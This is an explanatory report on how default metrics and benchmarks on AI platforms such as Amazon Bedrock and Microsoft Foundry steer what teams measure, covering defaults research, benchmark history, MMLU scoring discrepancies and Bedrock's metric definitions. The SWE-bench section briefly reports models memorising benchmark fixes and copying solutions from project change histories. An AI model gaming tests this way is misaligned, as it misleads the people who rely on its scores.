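# How default evaluation menus on AI platforms shape what organizations measure

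## What an evaluation menu is and how a default can steer measurement

An evaluation of an AI system tests how well the system does something its makers or users care about. Many organizations that build products on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to a written request) rent the model from a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, that also offers tools for testing it. An *evaluation menu* is the list of ready-made tests, datasets and metrics that a platform offers. A *default* is what a user gets, or what the platform recommends, when the user makes no choice, such as a metric already ticked, a suggested dataset or a preset passing score.

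Organizations that use these menus may measure what is easy and fail to measure the qualities their products depend on. Assessing this risk requires asking what a packaged metric computes, whether its label is accurate, and whether the menu determines what organizations measure. These questions need separate answers, because a badly labeled metric does little harm if nobody relies on it, and a well-built metric can still displace a more relevant test.

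### One team and its chatbot

Suppose an online retailer wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders, returns and refunds from the company's help pages. Its team has three candidate models and an account on Microsoft Foundry. The quickest way to compare the models is with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Microsoft supplies the dataset and the scoring together, so the team doesn't have to build either. The examples in its documentation include AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), ChemBench (2,785 chemistry questions) and TruthfulQA (790 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods). A model that passed 645 of the TruthfulQA questions would score 82%. None of these benchmarks tests answers about a returns policy. Microsoft acknowledges elsewhere that public benchmarks don't establish which model will perform best for a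 specific use, and it recommends using the team's own test data for that.

The team's second option is therefore to run the candidates on customer questions and score the replies with *built-in evaluators*, the platform's ready-made metrics. The work then divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the evaluation | What the platform offers | What the team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Benchmark datasets, or questions that a model generates | Realistic customer questions, the help pages, correct answers where they exist |
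| Metrics | Built-in evaluators such as Groundedness, Relevance and Task Completion | An account of what a good answer is in this shop |
| Judge model | Software that sends replies to a judge and collects the scores | The choice of judge, and the usage quota it consumes |
| Pass mark | A preset threshold | A reason to keep it or move it |
| Report | Scores for each run and comparisons between models | A decision about what to do when a score is low |

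The platform makes some of the choices in the middle column by default. According to Microsoft, the Foundry portal "preselects recommended evaluators" based on what the team is testing. For full conversations, it selects Customer Satisfaction, Task Completion, Coherence and Groundedness. For single replies to generated questions, it selects Relevance, Groundedness, Fluency and Coherence. The team can add or remove evaluators, but if it keeps the defaults, its choice of where the test questions come from also determines whether the evaluation checks that the chatbot finished the customer's task.

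Other gaps remain even if a team turns on every evaluator on the list. The chatbot vendor Yellow.ai offers ten evaluators, each with its own on/off switch, and warns in *Evaluators & Rules* that a judge can score a reply but cannot verify that the chatbot did the work behind it, such as looking up a booking. A chatbot that politely confirms a refund it never issued could still score well on tone and relevance. To catch such failures, a team needs a separate check or a *custom evaluator*, a metric the team defines for its own product. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators* recommends weighted custom criteria for qualities that general-purpose evaluators "can't capture". In its example of a reservations assistant, recognizing what the user wants has a weight of 9 and clear communication has a weight of 2.

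### Constructs, metrics and pass marks

The retailer wants its chatbot to be helpful. Helpfulness is a *construct*, the quality the team wants to measure. Nobody can read it directly off a transcript, so the team needs a *metric*, a rule that turns the system's outputs into a number meant to stand for the construct. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of nineteen practitioners who build products on language models, also uses helpfulness as its example. A team could use the rate of completed tasks, satisfaction scores or ratings of quality, but each would capture only some facets of helpfulness and might miss others. Satisfaction scores, for instance, can miss customers who give up and close the window, because they seldom fill in the survey.

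A *pass mark* is the value of a metric at which a result counts as good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues call it a criterion and treat setting it as a separate decision, because it involves judging what performance is acceptable. Foundry scores coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, with a default threshold of 3, according to Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators*. For the retailer, that threshold determines how muddled a reply about a refund can be before it counts as a failure.

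*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a metric as a measure of its construct. For example, *groundedness* is the degree to which the documents supplied to a model support its answer. If a help page gives an outdated return period, a chatbot that repeats it gives a fully grounded but wrong answer. The same score can therefore be a valid measure of groundedness but not of correctness. Because validity applies to the interpretation of a score rather than the score itself, the team has to gather evidence for the interpretation it wants. It could compare the scores with ratings by experienced support staff, or check whether customers who received high-scoring replies had to write in again.

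Many built-in evaluators rely on a *judge model*, a language model prompted to score another system's outputs. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* describes how this works on Bedrock. A generator model answers the prompts, and an evaluator model reads each prompt and answer and returns a score with an explanation. Each built-in metric uses a different prompt for the evaluator. The meaning of "completeness" on the platform therefore depends on the prompt's wording and on how the evaluator model responds to it. Changing the judge can shift the scores even if the chatbot stays the same, so Microsoft advises users to keep the judge constant when they compare systems.

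A benchmark run is a *model-level evaluation*, which tests the model alone. *Product-level evaluation* tests the whole system in its context of use. For the retailer, that includes the search through the help pages, the instructions to the model, the chat window and the customer. A chatbot can be poor even if its model has excellent benchmark scores, for example because the search step fetches the wrong page. Foundry can also test an agent, which is a model together with its instructions and tools. This covers more of the product than a benchmark does, but leaves out the chat window and the customer.

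### How a default can act

The most obvious effect of a default is that it saves effort. AWS's *Evaluate, compare, and select the best foundation models for your use case*, the post that introduced Bedrock's evaluation tool, presents built-in datasets and predefined metrics as relief from the "heavy lifting" of designing benchmarks. At launch, the automatic metrics covered qualities such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity, while friendliness, style and brand voice required human reviewers. A menu like this makes some qualities easier to measure and leaves others as hard as before, so a team with a deadline has a reason to choose the easier ones even if it considers them less important.

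Users can also take a default as a recommendation, and on Bedrock it is one. According to AWS's *Use built-in prompt datasets for automatic model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock*, a user who picks a task type gets a list of recommended metrics and, for each metric, recommended datasets. A team with no evaluation specialist may sensibly assume that a large vendor knows more about testing than they do. That assumption is reasonable for testing in general but weaker for the retailer's chatbot, because the vendor wrote the list for all its customers and knows nothing about this retailer's refunds.

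The default's remaining attraction is comparability. The team can compare its 82% on TruthfulQA with other models' scores, particularly if everyone used the same *harness*, software that runs many benchmarks on a model in a uniform way. If the 82% came from the team's own test, it could be compared only with the team's earlier results. A shared metric becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so a team may choose the default even knowing that it fits its product badly. Comparability over time is similarly attractive within one company. *Evaluators & Rules* tells users to set the evaluators once and leave them alone, so that they can compare this week's run with last week's. This is sound advice for tracking progress, but it also makes it harder to replace a metric that turns out to be poor.

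### What the behavioral evidence covers

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults for decades, mostly in choices that individuals make for themselves. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 study of organ donation as the standard teaching example. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine having just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, others read that residents were donors unless they declined, and the rest had to choose with nothing preset. Agreement to donate was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out and 79% with no default. Changing the preset answer took one click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

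Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands among four opt-in countries, and from 85.9% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria among opt-out countries. The opt-out figures count everyone who never objected as consenting, so they partly record inaction. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, they estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many. There may be a similar gap between the metrics a team leaves selected and the metrics that change what it builds.

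Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues later pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-in with an opt-out version of the same choice. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), and in yes-or-no choices by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. The researchers estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation and that the rest reflects real differences between studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) likewise reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did. The 27-point average is therefore not a reliable forecast of a default's effect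 in a new setting.

The meta-analysis also examined why effects varied. They were larger for consumer purchases and tended to be smaller for environmental choices. Two trained raters judged how far each study's design worked through endorsement (the default looks like advice), ease (staying put takes less effort) and endowment (the default feels like the status quo). Endorsement and endowment were associated with larger effects, but ease was not. The researchers urge caution about the result for ease because few studies varied how hard it was to switch. That difficulty may matter a great deal on an evaluation menu, where replacing a built-in metric can mean writing a new one, collecting data for it and checking that it works. None of the three channels covers comparability with other people's results.

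One good reason to doubt that engineering teams respond to defaults as shoppers do is their expertise. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, randomized the default for carbon offsets on the registration form of a conference of environmental economists. Among 240 participants, 39.3% paid for the offset when the form preselected "no", 43.2% when it preselected "yes" and 46.8% when it preselected nothing. The differences were not statistically significant. With about eighty people in each group, the study would probably have detected an effect of 27 points but could easily have missed one of ten. Environmental economists may also hold unusually firm views on offsets, whereas many capable engineers have no firm view on how to score a chatbot.

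Evidence on technical users points both ways. In an informal count, UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) found that programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of a program's options, while ordinary users rarely changed any. But *It Will Never Work in Theory* (2016) summarizes a study of a commercial storage system and two open-source projects in which most users set only 6.1% to 16.7% of the configuration parameters, though the people who configure such systems are hardly novices. The low figure shows that defaults persist among technical users, but not that they do harm, since many of those parameters may have had sensible defaults that nobody needed to change.

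Defaults influence organizations too, even though engineering teams, for example, have colleagues who can object and budgets to defend. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) followed more than 200,000 Swiss households and 8,000 enterprises whose suppliers had made renewable electricity the standard option. Around 80% of both groups stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. Electricity tariffs are peripheral to most businesses, which may explain some of the inertia, but defaults also affect more important decisions, such as takeover defenses. *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do* (Listokin, 2009) found that non-binding state laws on these defenses made an enormous difference to outcomes. Companies were also considerably less likely to change a default that favored management than one that favored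 investors. If evaluation works the same way, teams will be most likely to keep a default metric when it makes their product look good.

Organ donation is also a yes-or-no decision, whereas a team choosing evaluators can keep every preselected one and add ten of its own. Accepting the default therefore narrows what the team measures only if the default displaces something the team would otherwise have measured.

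### Four rival explanations

The retailer's evaluation report could contain exactly the metrics on the platform's menu for any of four reasons. The menu may have narrowed what the team measured, if the ready-made scores replaced a check on whether refunds reached customers. The menu may reflect what the platform's customers already wanted, if the vendor packaged metrics that teams had been running by hand. It may have added measurement, if the team would otherwise have launched after a few trial conversations. Or it may have had no effect on the team's decision, if the team filed the scores and chose the model on other grounds. Each explanation implies a different pattern before and after a menu changes.

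| Explanation | Before the menu arrives | When the vendor changes the menu |
|---|---|---|
| It narrows practice | Teams measure, or plan to measure, qualities that the menu lacks, and later drop them | Teams' metrics change with it although their products have not |
| It mirrors demand | Teams already run similar metrics by their own means | The new items match what teams were already doing, and practice barely moves |
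| It adds measurement | Teams run no systematic tests | New metrics appear in reports and no earlier ones disappear |
| Teams ignore it | Teams rely on their own tests and judgment, and go on doing so | Usage may rise or fall, but launch decisions stay the same |

The clearest evidence would come from a platform that randomly varied which evaluators it preselected, then recorded which ones teams kept, which custom evaluators they wrote and which scores they cited when they chose a model. The next best evidence is a dated change to a menu. In December 2024 Amazon added judge-model metrics to Bedrock, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation now includes LLM-as-a-judge (Preview)* (2024) states that the earlier automatic metrics had not correlated strongly with human evaluators. The menu was leading customers if they had trusted the old scores until that month and then switched to the new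 ones, but Amazon was following them if they had already built their own judges. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know what the same teams measured before the change.

Interviews can supply some of that history, along with the reasons for a choice. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described teams that "launch without evaluating", where a menu could add measurement. Another called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the team's purposes, which fits the view that teams ignore them. In a third case, a team settled on groundedness, an item on Foundry's menu, because it was the construct that colleagues rejected least and product managers understood best. An outsider who saw only the scores might well have attributed that choice to a vendor's default.

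## Shared benchmarks and test harnesses before the cloud menus

Shared tests of language software are decades older than the cloud platforms' menus. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the 1960s, when computer buyers began to run the same program on several machines rather than compare vendors' lists of features. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors received the same training data, and a referee scored their systems on the same task. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government funders wanted a more accurate picture of what their grants were buying.

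### Government tasks and answer keys

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) applied this method to reading. A US Navy research center started them, with DARPA's support, to encourage work on the automatic analysis of military messages. Each group received sample messages and instructions on what information to extract, and built a system to extract it. Shortly before the conference the organizers sent out new messages. The groups ran their systems on these without making any changes, and the organizers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand. Only groups that had taken the test could attend.

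Harman writes in *The Text Retrieval Conferences* that MUC's success inspired the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Defense launched TREC in 1992, and 28 groups took part in the first round. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* puts the first collection at two gigabytes of text and 50 search topics. Participants gained a much larger test collection than most could have built, and a common setting for comparing search methods. The sponsors also hoped to move research into commercial products faster, according to NIST's *About TREC*.

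In both series, the sponsor chose the task because it wanted software to do it. This made validity fairly simple to consider, since one could ask whether the test messages resembled those analysts had to read.

### GLUE and the average score

Later benchmarks had broader aims. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine English tests of single sentences or pairs of sentences to encourage systems that understand language in general. They took all nine from existing datasets, on the grounds that researchers in the field already considered these challenging and interesting. According to Raji and colleagues, the team started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether systems still had room to improve.

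Researchers gained a public ranking that was hard to game. They uploaded their system's answers to a website, which scored them, partly against unpublished labels, and ranked systems by their average score across the tasks. Each task had equal weight, so a test with 146 examples counted as much as one with 391,000. None of the systems in the original paper did better on the smaller test than always giving the most common answer.

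Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples to show where systems failed, for instance on double negation. The best system scored 28, while six researchers who labeled a sample averaged 80 on the same scale. The diagnostic results did not affect a system's rank, so a team that cared only about rank had little reason to study them.

### HELM's seven qualities

For their Stanford project HELM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead started with a list of what people might want to know about a model and then asked which items they could measure. They drew 32 qualities from the topics of AI conferences and sorted them by what measuring each one would require.

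| What measurement would require | Number of qualities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the model was made | 9 | Privacy, training efficiency |
| A model with a particular structure | 2 | Explainability, provenance |
| Access to the model's internals | 1 | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the broader system | 4 | Reliability, security |
| Knowledge of the social context | 9 | Accessibility, trustworthiness, user experience |
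| None of these | 7 | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency |

HELM's seven headline metrics are the last row. One of them, calibration, is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Liang and colleagues also reported training efficiency and environmental impact where developers had published figures, and separately tested some aspects of legality and credibility. But most of what the online retailer from the previous section would worry about, such as whether customers trust the chatbot and find it easy to use, falls in the rows they set aside. They chose what was feasible to measure, said so, and published a list of what was missing, but someone who sees only the seven labels cannot tell that they were narrowed down from a list of 32.

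Feasibility also shaped what the labels meant. For robustness, the team made small changes to the test text, such as typos, and recorded the model's worst result. They left out deliberate attacks because these would have taken too many queries. For fairness, they rewrote text in African American English or swapped terms for race and gender, because most datasets carry no information about the people involved. They accepted that this might make the measurement less specific. For toxicity, they relied on an outside classifier, Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that later retraining of the classifier changed HELM's ranking of models. The team sometimes chose a test for the data it came with. For sentiment analysis, they picked a set of film reviews because it included altered versions they could use to measure one kind of robustness.

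HELM nevertheless gave its users measurements they had lacked. The team ran 30 models from 12 organizations on 16 core scenarios under the same conditions. Earlier work had tested the average model on 17.9% of those scenarios, and HELM raised the figure to 96.0%. The earlier figure is low partly because the team chose the scenarios, so it reflects how little earlier evaluations overlapped with HELM and with each other more than how much testing developers had done. The extra metrics also revealed differences that a menu offering only accuracy would have hidden. One model, TNLG v2, answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, but only 38.9% after small changes to the text.

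Three of HELM's labels (accuracy, robustness and toxicity) also appeared on Amazon Bedrock's menu at launch. The shared words don't establish that Amazon took them from HELM, because Liang and colleagues had collected the terms from conferences where they were already common, and Amazon's engineers could have found them there too. A citation would be better evidence, as would matching text changes and scoring code in fmeval, Amazon's open-source evaluation library. The link between HELM and Microsoft Foundry is weaker still. Foundry's coherence and fluency are not among HELM's seven labels, and HELM's closest equivalent to groundedness is faithfulness, which checks whether an article supports its summary and applies only to summarization.

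### One model, two scores

HELM was one of two widely used harnesses. The other, the lm-evaluation-harness, came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, and outside contributors helped maintain it. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built a public ranking on it called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard originally used four tests, ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which *LLM Chronicles #7* describes as covering reasoning, general knowledge and bias. The aim, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, was to standardize evaluation with a curated set of tests and reproducible results. Hugging Face scored developers' open models on its spare computing capacity.

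Users soon noticed that LLaMA, the Meta model then at the top of the leaderboard, had a much lower score on MMLU than Meta had published. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so there seemed to be little room for disagreement. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran eight models through three versions of the test: the code from MMLU's creators, HELM's code and the harness's. Four of the eight models show the pattern.

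| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 percentage points under the harness. Hugging Face calls this a 30% difference, which is correct relative to the lower score. But GPT-NeoX-20B, which did little better than guessing (0.25) under the other two versions, gained at least 7 points, so the harness wasn't simply stricter. Across all eight models, the gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 0.38 to 0.19, and Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA-65B.

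The three prompts differed slightly. Each contained five solved examples, then the question, the options and the word "Answer:". The original code's prompt began with a line that named the subject, such as US foreign policy. HELM kept that line and put "Question:" before the question. The harness dropped the line and added both "Question:" and "Choices:".

The scoring differed much more. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The original code compared the probabilities of just four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the answer. A model could therefore earn the point even if it would have written something irrelevant, such as "Zygote". HELM scored the token the model would actually produce, so "Zygote" counted as wrong. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and full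 wording, rather than just the letters.

Scoring complete answers also makes the result depend on their wording. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If the correct answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a wrong answer has four tokens at 0.4 each, the products are about 0.001 and 0.026, and the wrong answer scores higher. An optional setting corrects for length by dividing the logarithm of each product by the number of tokens. That gives −0.69 for the correct answer and −0.92 for the wrong one, so the same model now gets the same question right.

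Complete-answer scoring is the most likely main cause of LLaMA's low result, since the original code and HELM agreed to within 0.025 on every model despite using different prompts and different scoring. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, though, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user reported that a fault in how the harness split text into tokens was lowering LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average. The thread and Hugging Face's account identify different versions of the code, so it is unclear whether this fault also contributed to the 0.488.

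Contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began recalculating the ranking but did not declare one method correct. Comparing the probabilities of only the four answer letters may inflate weak models' scores, and many commercial models don't provide those probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a later run in which models had to write out the answer letter. The run used the same prompts for every model except Claude, and all prompts and answers were made public. Until Hugging Face recalculated the ranking, anyone who picked a model from it was relying on a scoring rule that Hugging Face had taken from the harness.

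In the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, a user showed another fault in the harness. Its version of DROP, a reading test, graded everything a model wrote up to the first period, so a model that correctly answered "10" and then rambled about a basketball team lost marks. By mid-2024 the tests themselves had become too easy. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that models had reached baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some showed signs of contamination, meaning test material in their training data.

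The second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard replaced all four original tests with six harder ones. Hugging Face now lists the whole leaderboard as an archived project, which evaluated more than 11,000 models. Microsoft's Foundry documentation still includes TruthfulQA, which the leaderboard dropped in 2024, among its examples.

### How researchers converged on a few datasets

If convenience and comparability draw people to the same tests, researchers' choices of datasets should show it. Koch and colleagues looked for this pattern in Papers With Code, a public catalog that links machine-learning papers to datasets and tasks. For their main analysis, they counted 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers, grouped into 133 tasks such as face recognition.

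They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets in a task, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The researchers multiplied the coefficient by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient if papers had used them 24, 10, 4 and 2 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

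A shortage of datasets doesn't explain this. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created specifically for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for at least 57.8% of usage. In a separate count of 43,140 dataset uses, twelve institutions had introduced the datasets used in more than 50% of cases. Adding items to a menu may therefore do little to diversify people's choices if the familiar items are the ones that reviewers and rivals recognize.

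Language research was a partial exception. Concentration rose more slowly there than elsewhere, and whether it rose at all depended on the statistical model. In half of the language tasks, researchers borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time. The data end in 2020, before most companies had a language model to test, and they cover published research rather than product teams. Koch and colleagues give good reasons for some concentration. Researchers need to study a benchmark closely to find out whether it works, and large datasets are expensive to build. Their figures show that researchers converged, but not that they would otherwise have measured something more useful.

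### What a shared test can and cannot support

The LLaMA episode shows the value of standardization as well as its risks. Hugging Face could find out why the two scores differed because all three versions of the code were public, and it published the exact version of each so that others could repeat the comparison. Shared tests also let a small lab use data that a rich institution paid for. When maintainers give a changed test a new version number, readers know not to compare old scores with new ones.

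Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to treating any of them as a measure of general ability. What a dataset contains always depends on who made it and what was available. GLUE covers only English, and an analysis of the image benchmark ImageNet found that 45% of its pictures came from the United States. The same score can also mean different things on different tasks. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. An average across such tasks, or a single pass mark for all of them, has no clear interpretation.

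*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* also describes how claims about a benchmark become broader outside the laboratory. In 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI". Some of this exaggeration comes from readers and marketers, since Wang and colleagues had described GLUE as rewarding good performance on "a circumscribed set of tasks", although its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, encourages a broader claim. The position paper argues mainly from two cases, ImageNet and GLUE, so it can't show how often a benchmark leads a buyer to a worse choice. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) extends the criticism to companies' AI agents, arguing that many benchmarks don't test multi-step tool use or decisions under uncertainty.

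The two positions are largely compatible. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, which is roughly what MUC and TREC were, and they recommend error analysis, audits and purpose-built test cases for broader questions. The main disagreement is over using a shared test to predict performance on a task it doesn't contain, such as using TruthfulQA to predict how well a model will answer the retailer's questions about refunds.

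### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Even a well-defined task can stop being informative. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model tries to fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the result. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

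OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the suspicion that flaws in the test caused the remaining failures. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

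That percentage applies only to the hard problems, which makes it about 82 of the 500 problems in the whole set. If a model with no inside knowledge could pass none of those 82, its highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the record.

Some models already knew parts of the benchmark. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These findings don't show how many points any model gained from memory, but they mean a higher score could reflect more exposure to the answers as easily as more skill.

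OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified but later withdrew the recommendation. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. SWE-bench Verified is still in circulation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed", but a team that saw only the benchmark's name on a platform's list would miss that warning.

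## Amazon Bedrock: accuracy, robustness and toxicity

Amazon Web Services (AWS) added model evaluation to Bedrock on 29 November 2023, according to the *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. The automatic jobs still report accuracy, robustness and toxicity, as they did at launch. In *Create a model evaluation job with Amazon Bedrock*, accuracy means that outputs are "factually correct, coherent, and aligned with the intended task or query", and robustness covers "various types of challenges or perturbations". The computations behind these labels are much narrower than the definitions, and they vary by task.

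### Setting up a job

The retailer with the returns chatbot first chooses a model and one of four task types. It might reasonably pick general text generation, since AWS's *General text generation for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock* mentions chatbots as an application. The retailer then accepts or changes the recommended metrics and datasets, chooses where to store the results and starts the job. Bedrock sends the prompts to the model, scores the replies and produces a report. A job can have only one task type, so testing the same model on summaries as well would take a second job.

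AWS's *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock* sets out the full menu. In September 2026 it was as follows.

| Task type | Accuracy | Robustness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text generation | Real-world-knowledge score on T-REx | Word error rate on T-REx, BOLD and WikiText-2 | Classifier score on RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD |
| Text summarization | BERTScore on Gigaword | Change in BERTScore on Gigaword | Classifier score on Gigaword |
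| Question and answer | F1 on BoolQ, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA | Change in F1 on the same datasets | Classifier score on the same datasets |
| Text classification | Share of correct labels on Women's E-Commerce Clothing Reviews | Change in that share | None |

T-REx is a collection of facts from Wikipedia. WikiText-2 and BOLD also draw on Wikipedia, and use the beginnings of sentences as prompts. BOLD's prompts concern professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, NaturalQuestions has questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA has quiz questions. Gigaword pairs news articles with headlines. The recommended data would therefore help the retailer test how well a model recalls Wikipedia, but not whether it can explain a returns policy.

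### Four meanings of accuracy

Bedrock measures accuracy in general text generation with the real-world-knowledge score. AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock* describes the score as a check on factual knowledge but gives no formula. The formula is probably the one in Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, which describes Amazon's fmeval library as natively integrated into Bedrock. The team turned the T-REx dataset into 32,000 unfinished sentences, such as "Berlin is the capital of", in 15 categories. A reply scores 1 if it contains the expected answer, regardless of capitalization, and 0 otherwise.

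This rule favors models that write longer answers. "Germany, and is also its most populous city" scores 1, but so would a reply saying that Berlin is not the capital of Germany. The rule can also penalize a model for being more up to date than the dataset. One category is company ownership, so a model that correctly names the new owner after a recent sale would lose the point if the dataset still lists the old one.

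Schwöbel and colleagues call this test "factual knowledge" and list accuracy as a separate evaluation that doesn't apply to open-ended generation. Bedrock puts the same dataset under "Accuracy". A manager who reads the Bedrock report could easily think the score measures correct answers in general, when it measures recall of facts like capitals and company founders.

For question answering, Bedrock compares the words of the reply with the words of a reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of words in the reply that also appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the reply. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

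F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days and the reference answer is "30 days". The reply "You can return it within 30 days" has seven words, including both reference words, so P is 2/7, R is 1 and F1 is 0.44. The wrong reply "14 days" gets a higher F1 because it is shorter. It matches one word of two, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5.

AWS's *Accuracy*, a guide to the same metrics on Amazon's SageMaker platform, says they are less reliable when an answer can take several forms. It suggests recall for wordy models, but Bedrock's default is F1. Bedrock's guide also wrongly defines F1 as precision divided by recall. By that definition, a reply with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 would score 2, although the guide gives the maximum as 1. The error is probably only in the documentation, but a team that relied on it would misinterpret its results.

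Summaries rarely repeat a reference word for word, so for them Bedrock uses BERTScore. A second language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

The standard version matches each word of the summary with the most similar word in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. The same calculation in the other direction gives recall, and F1 combines the two. This allows for synonyms, but summaries with different meanings can still get similar scores. In an example from Schwöbel and colleagues, the reference summary is "It is fall." The summary "It is autumn." scores 0.98, and "It is summer." scores 0.93.

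AWS warns that BERTScore can be unreliable when one important word changes in a short text. Gigaword, the only summarization dataset on Bedrock's menu, uses short headlines as its reference summaries. The fmeval paper instead describes a dataset of government reports whose reference summaries average 553 words.

Classification accuracy is the simplest of the four. The model reads a clothing review and predicts whether the customer recommends the product, and its score is the share of reviews it labels correctly. The main complication is the format of the reply, because fmeval looks for the label itself by default. A model that writes "negative" where the dataset has 0 gets no credit.

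### Toxicity on quiz questions

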